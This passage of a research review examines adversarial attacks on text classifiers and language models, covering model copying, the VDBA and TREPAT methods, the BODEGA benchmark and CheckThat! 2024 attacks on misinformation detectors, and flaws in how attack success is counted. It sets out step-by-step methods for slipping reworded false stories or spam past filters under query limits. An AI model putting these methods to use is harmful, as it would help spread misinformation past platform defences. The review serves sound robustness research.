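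Strong noise lowered transfer the most but made the service too inaccurate to be useful. The copies were more accurate than their targets (82.7% compared with 63.2% on Trustpilot), probably because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of answers. The transfer rates in that row are hard to interpret. With σ = 0.5, the Trustpilot target misclassified 36.8% of ordinary reviews but supposedly only 28.3% of adversarial ones. He et al. may have tested the altered texts on the target without noise, or only on reviews it had classified correctly.

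Krishna and colleagues tested two other defences. The first, a detector, distinguished their Wikipedia-based queries from genuine MNLI inputs with 99.3% accuracy, but it would be less accurate on the real reviews and articles that He and colleagues sent. The second, watermarking, returns wrong answers to 0.1% of queries so that the owner can later identify a copy that repeats them. This helps only if the owner can query the copy, and an attacker who uses the copy to prepare evasions can keep it private.

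*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six extraction attacks on language models that return only text. It evaluates the copies on capability, fidelity to the target and whether they can be traced back to it.

### Clustering texts in place of the target's answers

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, assume an attacker who can't query the target and has no labelled data. Their Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA) starts with unlabelled texts of the kind the target handles and makes up its own labels:

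1. **Clustering.** A pre-trained language model turns each text into a vector, and a standard algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into two groups. The group number serves as the label.
2. **Training.** The attacker trains a 12-layer transformer to tell the two groups apart, then divides each group again and trains further models on the smaller groups. Three rounds produce seven models by this description, though the paper gives the number as eight.
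3. **Attack.** Five existing attacks, including BAE, HotFlip and TextBugger, alter each text against every model.
4. **Selection.** VDBA discards a candidate if the substitute's confidence fell by less than 0.35 or if its similarity to the original is below 0.85. It scores the rest as 3 × the fall in confidence + similarity, and sends the best one.

A candidate with a fall of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.92 scores 2.42, so it ranks above one with a fall of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.98, which scores 2.18.

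The method assumes that moving a text out of a broad group will also change its narrower label. In the paper's example, if one model no longer classifies an image as a dog, another should no longer classify it as a corgi. But k-means may group film reviews by subject or length instead of sentiment, and the attacker has no labels to check the groups against.

The table shows success rates on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions.

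| Target | SST-5 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 52.1% | 43.2% |
| BERT | 49.8% | 46.2% |
| RoBERTa | 45.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2 | 46.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 27.7% |

VDBA outperformed eight other attacks on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, where those attacks could make up to 35 queries per text. However, VDBA combines five attacks, while the others were each used alone. Adversarial training of BERT reduced the success rate to 22.3% on SST-5 and 23.9% on Emotion.

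These rates probably overstate the danger. Wang and colleagues count any change in the target's label as a success, including a change from "positive" to "very positive", even if the original label was wrong. They report a 19.4% success rate on film reviews against a RoBERTa model trained to sort questions, which has no correct label for a film review. Against a RoBERTa model with 28 emotion labels, the rate was 85.7%. Finer labels are easier to change, and the paper doesn't report how often replacing words with random synonyms would change them.

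Tests with very few texts raise more doubt about what the substitutes contribute. With five texts to learn from, VDBA still changed DistilBERT's label on 45.3% of SST-5 sentences, compared with 52.1% when it had all 2,210. Five texts can teach a model very little about sentiment, so much of the success may come from the amount of editing, especially as the average similarity to the original fell from 0.950 to 0.903.

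*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lets the attacker ask the target to label 50 texts. The attacker clusters the texts and labels together into three groups, trains a surrogate on the groups, and then alters each text to move it towards the group least like it. The 50 labels didn't help consistently. With one attempt per text, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 40.8% of Emotion texts, 13 percentage points more than VDBA, but on 32.0% of SST-5 texts, three points less than VDBA.

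GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was easier to fool than GPT-4o, with attack success rates of 50.3% and 50.8%. When GPT-4o paraphrased each text from the Emotion dataset before classification, the success rate fell to 21.4% against GPT-4o and 36.0% against GPT-4.1.

### What each attacker needs and gets

| | Copying the target | VDBA | Follow-up to VDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed from the target | 7,098 to 520,000 in the main tests | None | 50 labels |
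| Texts needed | Unlabelled texts from a related field | Up to 2,210 unlabelled texts like the target's | 50 such texts |
| Model obtained | A working classifier, 85% to 94% accurate | Several rough two-way classifiers | One rough three-way classifier |
| Reported success | 35% to 65% with matching BERT models | 28% to 52% | 32% to 51% with one attempt |

The last row can't be used to rank the attacks because He et al. measured how often examples made on the copy also fooled the target, while the other two papers counted changed labels. Copying the target has the clearest benefit beyond evasion because it also gives the attacker a usable classifier.

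Copying the target takes many queries, but they only have to be made once. The 112,000 queries used for the AG News copy would be enough to attack 1,120 texts directly at 100 queries each, so copying suits a spammer with thousands of messages better than someone with one article to get past a filter. The queries can also be ordinary, varied texts, which should attract less attention than a hundred versions of the same message. Dai and colleagues' method needs far fewer queries, but they didn't use their copies to make adversarial examples, so it remains unclear whether such rough copies are good enough for evasion.

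## BODEGA and CheckThat! 2024: misinformation detectors as targets

Few people have a reason to disguise a film review, but someone whose false story keeps getting blocked has a strong reason to reword it. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark around that situation. BODEGA runs the same attacks on the same targets in four tasks, each with the labels "credible" and "non-credible":

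- **Hyperpartisan news:** The target reads a whole article. The correct label is "non-credible" if the publisher is strongly partisan.
- **Propaganda:** The target reads one sentence from a news article and decides whether it uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving.
- **Fact-checking:** The target reads a claim with passages from Wikipedia and decides whether they support or refute it.
- **Rumours:** The target reads a Twitter post with its replies and decides whether the thread began with a rumour.

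The attacker has 400 to 416 texts to alter in each task. Przybyła and colleagues call the setting "grey-box" because the attacker sees the target's scores, a general description of its architecture and its training data, but not its weights. They set no query budget.

Seven of the eight attacks use the scores to guide their search: TextFooler, DeepWordBug, PWWS, BAE, BERT-ATTACK, the genetic attack and a version of PSO. The eighth, SCPN, paraphrases whole sentences without using the scores. The targets are a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with about a million parameters, BERT, and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma. A later version of the paper added the Gemma models, which date from 2024.

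### A score that penalises clumsy changes

The BODEGA score of an altered text is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the target's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to score how closely two sentences match in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − d / L, where L is the length of the longer text and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

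Przybyła and colleagues use the invented headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Replacing "approaching" with "coming" takes seven character edits in the 67-character headline, so character similarity is 1 − 7/67 = 0.90. If the BLEURT score is also 0.90 and the label changes, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

SCPN changes many labels but scores poorly because its paraphrases differ too much from the original texts. In fact-checking, it changed the label of 66% of texts, but its successful paraphrases averaged only 0.30 for similarity in meaning and 0.33 for similarity in characters. A text with those values scores 1 × 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.10, and counting the failures as zeros lowers the average to 0.07. On news articles, SCPN changed 82% of the labels, but its score rounds to 0.00.

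The basic version of the test counts any change of label, even one that corrects the target classifier's mistake, so the confusion score is not quite the same as the attack success rate. A "targeted" version uses only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged.

### Were the larger models harder to fool?

The table shows the best attack score for each target in the basic test. The figure in brackets is the target's F-score on unaltered texts, which combines the share of non-credible texts it flags with the share of flagged texts that are non-credible.

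| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.64 (0.71) | 0.60 (0.75) | 0.55 (0.78) | 0.45 (0.76) |
| Propaganda | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.64) | 0.50 (0.63) | 0.44 (0.68) |
| Fact-checking | 0.61 (0.75) | 0.53 (0.94) | 0.57 (0.97) | 0.58 (0.97) |
| Rumours | 0.32 (0.62) | 0.20 (0.75) | 0.30 (0.76) | 0.21 (0.72) |

The BiLSTM was the easiest target in every task. Przybyła and colleagues also conclude that newer language models are often more vulnerable than BERT. Their strongest evidence is the targeted fact-checking test, where the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma, 27% higher than the 0.41 against BERT. In the targeted test on hyperpartisan news, the score was higher against BERT (0.57) than against the larger Gemma (0.31).

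The conclusion that larger models are easier to fool depends on looking only at the best attack, though a determined attacker would use whichever attack works best. The full results don't show that the conclusion holds generally. Even in the targeted fact-checking test, five of the eight attacks scored lower against the larger Gemma than against BERT. Over all tasks and attacks in the basic test, attacks scored lower against the larger Gemma in 22 of 32 comparisons and higher in eight. In the targeted test, they scored lower in 16 and higher in 14.

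The type of edit made a large difference to how many labels an attack changed. The next table shows the share changed by BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, and in brackets the share changed by DeepWordBug, which misspells them.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 98% (53%) | 96% (29%) | 91% (31%) | 75% (18%) |
| Propaganda | 80% (38%) | 70% (36%) | 72% (19%) | 67% (12%) |
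| Fact-checking | 86% (58%) | 77% (53%) | 83% (9%) | 85% (6%) |
| Rumours | 79% (24%) | 44% (23%) | 73% (15%) | 52% (12%) |

In fact-checking, misspellings changed more than half of BERT's labels but only 6% of the larger Gemma's. The BiLSTM in this benchmark reads BERT's word pieces, and misspellings worked about equally well against it and BERT in three of the four tasks. This is consistent with the 63-model study, which found that tokenization matters. The Gemma models differ from BERT in more than size. They split text differently and learned from far more text, which may have included many misspellings. Unlike with BERT, Przybyła and colleagues trained them by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

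### Long texts take more queries

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) gives the average text lengths. The table lists them alongside BERT-ATTACK's results, averaged over the four targets.

| Task | Words per text | Queries per text | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 76 | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 153 | 83% |
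| Rumours | 320 | 860 | 62% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 910 | 90% |

Long texts need more queries but aren't always harder to attack. A news article has many words an attacker can change, and since it usually repeats its message, a few changes seldom alter its meaning. But in a rumour thread, each reply may carry its own evidence, so the attacker may have to change many replies. The genetic attack scored best on propaganda but needed almost 900 queries per sentence.

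### CheckThat! 2024: six teams and a late target

In 2024, the benchmark became a competition, Task 6 of the CheckThat! lab at the CLEF conference. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. The organisers added a fifth task, misinformation about COVID-19 in tweets, and gave the teams BiLSTM and BERT classifiers at the start. One week before the deadline, they revealed a third target, a RoBERTa classifier with adversarial training. They had trained it for one round on ordinary texts, attacked it with BERT-ATTACK, and trained it for another round on data that included the successful adversarial examples.

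OpenFact, the winning team, combined several attacks, as OASIS does. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes a change to how BERT-ATTACK ranks words. The modified version tries up to 36 replacements for each word and ranks the words by the best result, whereas the original masks each word to see how much it matters. This avoids the main fault of ranking by deletion, but could take about 25,000 queries for an average news article. If the attack failed, the team switched to a genetic search. For three of the tasks, the team used CLARE, which can also insert and merge words.

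TextTrojaners came second with BeamAttack, which works on several partly altered texts at once. At each step, it can replace a word with one that a language model proposes to fit the context, delete the word, or leave it unchanged. It stops after finding several texts that fool the target and submits the one closest to the original.

This table shows the BODEGA scores averaged over the five tasks, with the share of labels changed in brackets. TurQUaz, in third place, altered characters and split words.

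| Entry | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.78 (95%) | 0.75 (93%) | 0.70 (92%) |
| TextTrojaners | 0.78 (99%) | 0.71 (95%) | 0.63 (97%) |
| TurQUaz | 0.61 (91%) | 0.49 (77%) | 0.35 (55%) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.51 (85%) | 0.43 (72%) | 0.34 (57%) |

Adversarial training did little to stop the two leading teams from flipping the classifier's labels, but they made larger changes to the text. TextTrojaners also used more queries, averaging about 1,500 per text against the BiLSTM, 4,600 against BERT and 7,500 against RoBERTa. On rumours, it made more than 15,000 queries per text against RoBERTa. The organisers recommend restricting access to the classifier as a first defence, and an ordinary query limit would have prevented this attack.

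### Human judges reversed the ranking

The organisers then had people compare 100 successful texts from each team's fact-checking attacks on RoBERTa with the originals. One participant and one organiser judged each pair, and a third person settled disagreements. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, an estimate of the share of all texts for which the attack both changed the label and preserved the meaning.

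| Team | Main changes | BODEGA score | Labels changed | Meaning preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replaced or deleted words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replaced, inserted or merged words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
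| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

By this estimate, the two teams with the highest scores produced the fewest usable texts. TextTrojaners' altered texts averaged 0.84 on BLEURT, used to measure how well they kept their meaning, yet the judges thought that 63% had changed their meaning and 30% made no sense. The team's follow-up paper, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, attributes the changed meanings to the language model, which generates words that fit the sentence but may well have the opposite meaning. The team suspects that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

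Fact-checking is an especially severe test because changing a single year can make a true claim false. The original BODEGA paper had already found such cases among the highest-scoring texts that BERT-ATTACK made against the BiLSTM. The meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply in five of 20 fact-checking texts and eight of 20 rumour threads, but in only one of 20 news articles and none of 20 propaganda sentences. The competition's word-replacement attacks may therefore have preserved meaning better in the news and propaganda tasks.

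SINAI's attack swaps letters for similar-looking characters, such as "l" for "1", which the organisers suggest can deceive the eye. The judges saw the differences highlighted, so SINAI's 99% shows that the meaning survived but doesn't show whether a reader would miss the change. A platform could also undo many of these swaps by converting unusual characters back to ordinary letters before classifying a text.

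### RoBERTa's late arrival did not test transfer

The teams' results on RoBERTa don't test transfer, even though RoBERTa appeared as a target after they had developed their attacks. The teams could query RoBERTa and make new texts for it instead of sending it the texts they had made against BERT. Lewoniewski and colleagues report running their modified BERT-ATTACK directly on RoBERTa in fact-checking, where it used 214 queries per text and changed 84% of the labels. TextTrojaners went further and chose separate settings for each combination of task and target.

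The results show that a week was enough for the teams to apply their methods to a new model, but not how often the same altered text would fool both BERT and RoBERTa. They also don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the competition didn't include an ordinarily trained RoBERTa for comparison.

### Rewriting with a language model and 50 queries

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion asked what an attacker could do with only 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day. Their attack, TREPAT, has four steps:

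1. It splits the text into sentences or shorter phrases.
2. It asks a language model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, to rewrite each piece in a more formal or less formal style.
3. It breaks each rewrite into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in".
4. It adds these changes one at a time, keeping the five versions that lower the target's score most, until the label changes.

The table shows the share of labels TREPAT changed, with BERT-ATTACK's share under the same limit in brackets.

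| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 55% (48%) | 39% (35%) | 49% (41%) | 39% (36%) |
| Fact-checking | 58% (33%) | 44% (31%) | 33% (32%) | 34% (33%) |
| Rumours | 21% (6%) | 14% (5%) | 18% (7%) | 18% (7%) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 21% (0%) | 19% (0%) | 15% (0%) | 13% (0%) |

BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of the labels on news articles with unlimited queries but none with a limit of 50, because it reached the limit while still ranking the words. In fact-checking, TREPAT was less effective against both Gemma models than against BERT, the reverse of the result behind the 27% figure.

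A simpler version of TREPAT submits the rewrites whole. It changed more labels on every target, reaching 43% on news articles against the BiLSTM, but the texts were less similar to the originals. The advantage of rewriting depends on the query limit, and BeamAttack became more competitive at 250 queries per text.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. In fact-checking, they found its language less natural more often than not, partly because of repetitions such as "american 1986 american movie". These judgements were relative, so they don't show how many texts fully kept their meaning. TREPAT also needs access to the classifier's scores.

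### Fact-checkers that look up their own evidence

BODEGA's fact-checking classifiers receive the evidence together with the claim. The systems that Bethany and colleagues attacked in their April 2026 study first search for evidence and then judge the claim, so a rewrite can work by disrupting either step. With ten label-only queries, GPT-4o's rewrites fooled the three modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims.

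Perplexity's Sonar classified 86.2% of unaltered claims correctly, compared with 82.4% for the system built on GPT-4o mini and 71.2% for the one built on Qwen2-VL-72B. About 85% of the claims in the dataset were false, so a program that always answered "false" would be about as accurate as Sonar.

A fourth system, ClaimBuster, finds evidence by matching words, and the attack succeeded against it on 97% of claims. But Bethany and colleagues counted the answer "not enough info" as an error, and rewritten claims often produced that answer. Many of these successes may therefore be cases where ClaimBuster found no match, which is less useful to someone spreading a false claim than having it accepted as true.

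The study also tested TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two similar attacks, using a RoBERTa classifier as the surrogate. These attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences, since even the simpler version of their attack, which never learns from failed attempts, did much better. But that version could also test its rewrites on the real target, while the word-level attacks could query only the surrogate, at most ten times per claim. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence that word-level changes transfer poorly to such systems.

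When GPT-4o simplified each claim before the system read it, the attack's success rate fell by nearly half on the GPT-4o mini system and Sonar, and by about two thirds on the Qwen system. Bethany and colleagues do not report accuracy on ordinary claims after simplification. They also apparently simplified rewrites made against the undefended systems, so an attacker who could query the defended system might find rewrites that still fool it after simplification. They did not test whether a whole-sentence rewrite that fools one system also fools the others.

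## How success and accuracy are counted, and why the figures conflict

LeapAttack, a label-only attack with a random start, fooled BERT on 97.13% of Yelp reviews when Guo and colleagues tested it, and on 6.1% when Liang and colleagues did. Both figures may be correct, because the two teams allowed different numbers of queries and very probably accepted different amounts of editing.

Guo and colleagues allowed 200 queries per review, and their successful texts differed from the originals in 23.03% of words on average. Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries, and their successful texts differed in 2.6% of words on average. For a 140-word review, that is about 32 words compared with four.

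The query budget can't explain most of the gap. Both teams, like Liu and colleagues, gave LeapAttack 100 queries against BERT on MR, but the results still range from 37.6% to 93.6%. The table compares success rates against BERT with 100 queries, with the perturbation rate in brackets where reported.

| Attack and dataset | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
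| LeapAttack, MR | 93.6% (17.0%) | 63.1% | 37.6% (5.0%) |
| LeapAttack, AG News | 78.0% (31.8%) | 30.4% | – |
| TextFooler, MR | 51.9% (13.9%) | 47.1% | – |
| TextFooler, AG News | 16.1% (6.3%) | 18.8% | – |

The first two teams nearly agree on TextFooler, so their BERT models were probably about equally easy to fool. They disagree on LeapAttack by 30 and 48 points. A limit on the share of changed words would produce this pattern. TextFooler starts from the original text and stops as soon as the predicted label changes, while LeapAttack has to use queries to undo its early changes. A limit of 15%, which Liu and colleagues set for their own attack, would rule out many of LeapAttack's texts and fewer of TextFooler's. They don't say whether the limit also applied to the rival attacks, but it probably did, given these figures.

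Guo and colleagues state no limit at all. Liang and colleagues use one that depends on the queries left:

h = min(h_max, h_base + R / L)

Here h is the largest share of words the attack may change, R is the number of remaining queries and L is the number of words. With h_base at 10%, a 133-word review and 40 remaining queries, the second term is 40%, so h_max would usually set the limit. Liang and colleagues don't give a value for h_max or say whether the rule applied to LeapAttack.

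LeapAttack's perturbation rate of only 2.6% with 100 queries suggests that some strict limit did apply. In Guo and colleagues' test, LeapAttack changed fewer words when it had more queries: 23.0% with 200, 17.0% with 400 and 12.6% with 600. By that trend, it should have changed more than 23% with 100.

The denominators probably differ too. Liang and colleagues seem to include texts that the target misclassified before the attack and count them as successes. Their perturbation rates are further evidence of this. Their MR sentences average 18 words, so replacing one word changes about 5.6% of a typical sentence. LeapAttack changed an average of only 5.0% of words against BERT, which suggests that some of its "successes" contained no changes. Correcting for BERT's original errors lowers LeapAttack's success rate to about 27% on MR and 3% on Yelp, which further widens the conflict with Guo and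 colleagues' results.

### The replacement rules on AG News

The word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues show a similar conflict, and here it affects the comparison between architectures.

| Test on AG News | BERT | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 33.0% | 75.9% | 75.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 22.4% | 23.5% | 22.2% |

In the first row, BERT is less than half as easy to fool as the other two models, but in the second, the architecture makes no difference. Liu and colleagues also allowed ten tries per text, which should have raised their figures.

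The limits on how many words could be changed explain part of the fall. Yuan and colleagues let the rules change 30% of the words, or about 13 in an AG News item. If Liu and colleagues applied their 15% limit to the rules, they allowed about six changes.

The surrogates also differ, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall in success rates. For AG News, Yuan and colleagues' best group of six for PWWS contained LSTMs and CNNs as well as RoBERTa. In Liu and colleagues' test, only BERT had close relatives among its surrogates. This would weaken the rules most against the LSTM and the CNN, and success rates against those two did fall by about 70%, compared with 32% for BERT. However, Yuan and colleagues' own transfer rates to LSTMs were only a fifth lower from the BERT family than from other LSTMs.

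Liu and colleagues got equal results across the models on AG News but not on IMDB, where the same rules fooled BERT less than half as often as the CNN or the LSTM.

### How clean accuracy affects a comparison

Suppose one model classifies 96% of unaltered texts correctly and another 80%, and an attack makes half of each model's correct answers wrong. Their accuracies under attack are 0.96 × 0.50 = 48% and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. The attack's success rate is 50% against both, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from the models' accuracy on unaltered texts.

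The two measures can rank the models in opposite orders. If the attack succeeded on 55% of the first model's correct texts, that model would be easier to fool, but its accuracy under attack would still be higher, at 43.2%. The success rate is the better measure for studying whether an architecture resists attack. Someone choosing a filter also needs the accuracy under attack, which shows how many texts the filter will still classify correctly.

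Clean accuracies for the same architecture and dataset can differ greatly between papers:

| Dataset | Reported by | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Jin and colleagues | 86.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| MR | Liang and colleagues | 85.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| MR | Liu and colleagues | 96.7% | 94.6% | 83.6% |
| AG News | Jin and colleagues | 94.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| AG News | Liu and colleagues | 93.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
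| Yelp | Liang and colleagues | 96.5% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | Liu and colleagues | 97.1% | 92.5% | 94.4% |

On AG News and Yelp, the papers agree to within 1.5 points. On MR, the CNN's accuracy differs by 18 points across the papers. The CNN is 11 points more accurate than the LSTM in Liu and colleagues' test but slightly less accurate than the LSTM in the other two papers.

These differences matter most when a success rate includes the target's original errors. Suppose an attack flips 40% of the correct answers on MR from both Liang and colleagues' CNN and Liu and colleagues' CNN. Counting the original errors as successes would raise the rate to 54% for the first CNN and 43% for the second.

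Some of the high accuracies may come from testing models on texts they had seen in training. Liang and colleagues report 97.6% on MR for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, but only 85.0% for BERT itself. SST-2 and MR take their sentences from the same collection, so a model trained on SST-2 may have seen some of MR's test sentences. On SST-2, Liang and colleagues' BERT reached 98.6%, while Krishna and colleagues' larger BERT reached 93.1%. Liang and colleagues drew their SST-2 test texts at random from the corpus, so some may have been training sentences. Models are often more confident about texts they were trained on, so attacks on those texts may fail more often than attacks on new ones.

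Neither Guo and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report the clean accuracy of their target models, so readers can't convert their success rates into accuracy under attack or check whether one of the models was unusually weak.

### The choice of attack can reverse the ranking

Weaker attacks also tend to produce better texts, because they change less. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore adjusted each attack until the target's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell to roughly 90%, 80% or 70%, and compared the altered texts at each level. As the gradient-based attack HotFlip lowered the accuracy of an LSTM with a self-attention layer from 92.5% to 75.3%, the overlap between its altered texts and the originals, measured by BLEU, fell from 92.6 to 80.0 out of 100.

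Their results also show that an architecture can look strong against one attack and weak against another. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, HotFlip lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 13 points when limited to changing one word per text, but lowered the two LSTMs' accuracy by only about four. TextFooler, allowed to change up to seven words, instead brought the LSTMs down to between 71% and 74%, while the CNN's accuracy stayed at about 87% however the researchers adjusted the attack.

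Xu and colleagues conclude that CNNs are more vulnerable than LSTMs. But their results on short Yelp reviews for TextFooler, the only black-box attack they tested, suggest that LSTMs are more vulnerable when the attacker has no access to the model's gradients.

### What a transfer rate counts

If an attack fools the source model on 800 of 1,000 texts, and 40% of those 800 also fool the target model, the target misclassifies 320 texts, or only 32% of all the texts attacked.

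Even the 320 may include texts that the target would have misclassified without any changes. Let r be the measured transfer rate and e the share of the same texts that the target got wrong before the attack. If all of those remain wrong, the transfer rate among the texts that the target first got right is

(r − e) / (1 − e)

If a classifier mislabels 80 of 800 texts (10%) before an attack and 320 (40%) after it, the attack caused only 240 of those errors. The corrected transfer rate is therefore 33%, or 240 of the 720 texts the classifier originally labeled correctly. The correction matters more when transfer is low. If the error rate rises from 10% to only 15%, the corrected rate is 5.6%.

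Yuan and colleagues don't mention excluding texts that BERT already misclassified before the attack. Their transfer rate from a word-level CNN to BERT is 12%, which is low enough for these errors to matter. If BERT had 94% clean accuracy, it would misclassify about 6% of ordinary AG News items without any attack. If it misclassified the original versions of the attacked texts at the same rate, the corrected transfer rate would be about 6%, half the published figure. The true value is probably higher, because texts that the CNN classified correctly before the attack are probably easier than average for BERT too.

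Yuan and colleagues subtract base rates only when they rank the four factors. The average rates for each pair of architectures, which other researchers are more likely to quote, still include the base rates.

Research on images has similar problems. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found no standard criteria for evaluating transfer attacks, so they tested many published methods under the same conditions. Some newer methods did no better than older ones. With ResNet-50 as the source model, MI-FGSM, from 2018, had an average success rate of 38.3%, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 32.3%.

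But these averages include ResNet-50, the model the attacks used to generate their examples. MI-FGSM fooled it on 99.9% of images. Without ResNet-50, the average falls to 33.1% across the other 12 targets, which is a fairer measure of transfer.

### Do the altered texts keep their label?

An attack on a sentiment classifier would be trivial if it could replace "amazing" with "awful", because that changes the sentiment of the review itself. Xu and colleagues therefore asked readers to judge the sentiment of altered Yelp reviews without seeing the originals. They used 50 texts from each of three attacks on the LSTM with self-attention, and 50 unaltered reviews for comparison. Each attack was set to the strength that reduced the model's accuracy to about 75%. TYC and HotFlip are both white-box attacks.

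| Reviews | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Readers failed to give the expected label to 31% of TextFooler's texts, but also to 14% of unaltered reviews, so the attack itself may account for only about 17 percentage points. These figures are rough because each group had only 50 texts.

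The same study found that TYC's texts transferred best to BERT and TextFooler's worst. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler changing as few words as possible and moving a text only just across one model's decision boundary. TYC's texts may also transfer well because TYC damages them. If the damage changes a review's sentiment, BERT is right to change its label, but the transfer rate still counts the new label as an error.

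The wording of the question also affects what readers report. Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, share Hauser and colleagues' concern about asking people whether two nearly identical texts are similar. They instead ask readers to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the meaning is preserved, and accept an altered text only if its average rating reaches a set minimum.

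Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label the sentiment of 50 MR sentences and 50 IMDB reviews that each of five label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT. The volunteers gave LBA's texts their original label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. For the other four attacks, the MR figure was between 62.8% and 67.5%. The volunteers did not label unaltered texts, so some of the disagreement may come from reviews that were ambiguous before they were altered.

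In a separate check, GPT-4o labelled the original and altered texts, though the altered ones came from attacks with a smaller query budget. Its accuracy on MR fell from 91.5% on the originals to 66.2% on LBA's versions. On IMDB, it fell only from 93.3% to 91.9%. GPT-4o's mistakes don't prove that a label changed, because an altered text might fool it too. Still, its results are close to the volunteers', and both suggest that the attacks change the correct label much more often in short texts than in long ones.

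Counting only the altered texts that kept their label reverses the order of the two datasets. With the query budgets used in the volunteers' test, LBA fooled BERT on 93.6% of MR sentences and 88.8% of IMDB reviews. Multiplying these rates by the share of texts that kept their label gives about 66% for MR (0.936 × 0.704) and 80% for IMDB (0.888 × 0.906). These estimates come from small samples, but they suggest that genuine evasions were more common among the long reviews.

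Comparisons between architectures could change in the same way. LBA changed 3.9% of the words in IMDB reviews to fool BERT, but only 2.2% to fool the CNN and 1.9% to fool the LSTM. More of the texts that fooled BERT may therefore no longer fit their original label, which would make BERT look more vulnerable than it is. The volunteers judged only texts made against BERT, so we can't use their answers to check whether this happened more often with BERT than with the other two models.

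Automatic measures are a poor substitute for human readers. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated jumbled strings of words as highly acceptable. In Liang and colleagues' test on Yelp, all six attacks scored between 99.3 and 99.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, which is too close to show which attack kept the correct label more often.

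### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

In one published example, LBA changes a restaurant review's description of the service from "top notch" to "top buttocks". The review is still clearly favourable, but any reader would notice the change.

Whether it matters that readers notice an attack's changes to a text depends on what the attacker wants. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, a 2022 paper by Yangyi Chen and colleagues, argues that security research should start from the goals of real attackers, who often have no need to be subtle. A spammer needs the message to pass the filter and the recipient to understand it, so the attack still works if the recipient notices some odd spelling.

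An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), takes the opposite view. It argues that a practical attack must go unnoticed and preserve grammar and meaning, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and broken sentences. It accepts obvious errors only when the purpose is to make a model more robust.

Both positions leave out some cases. A grammar checker stops an attack only if the platform uses one, and ordinary users make so many mistakes that blocking every error would also block many harmless posts. But someone spreading a false news story needs readers to believe it, and obvious tampering could make it less convincing.

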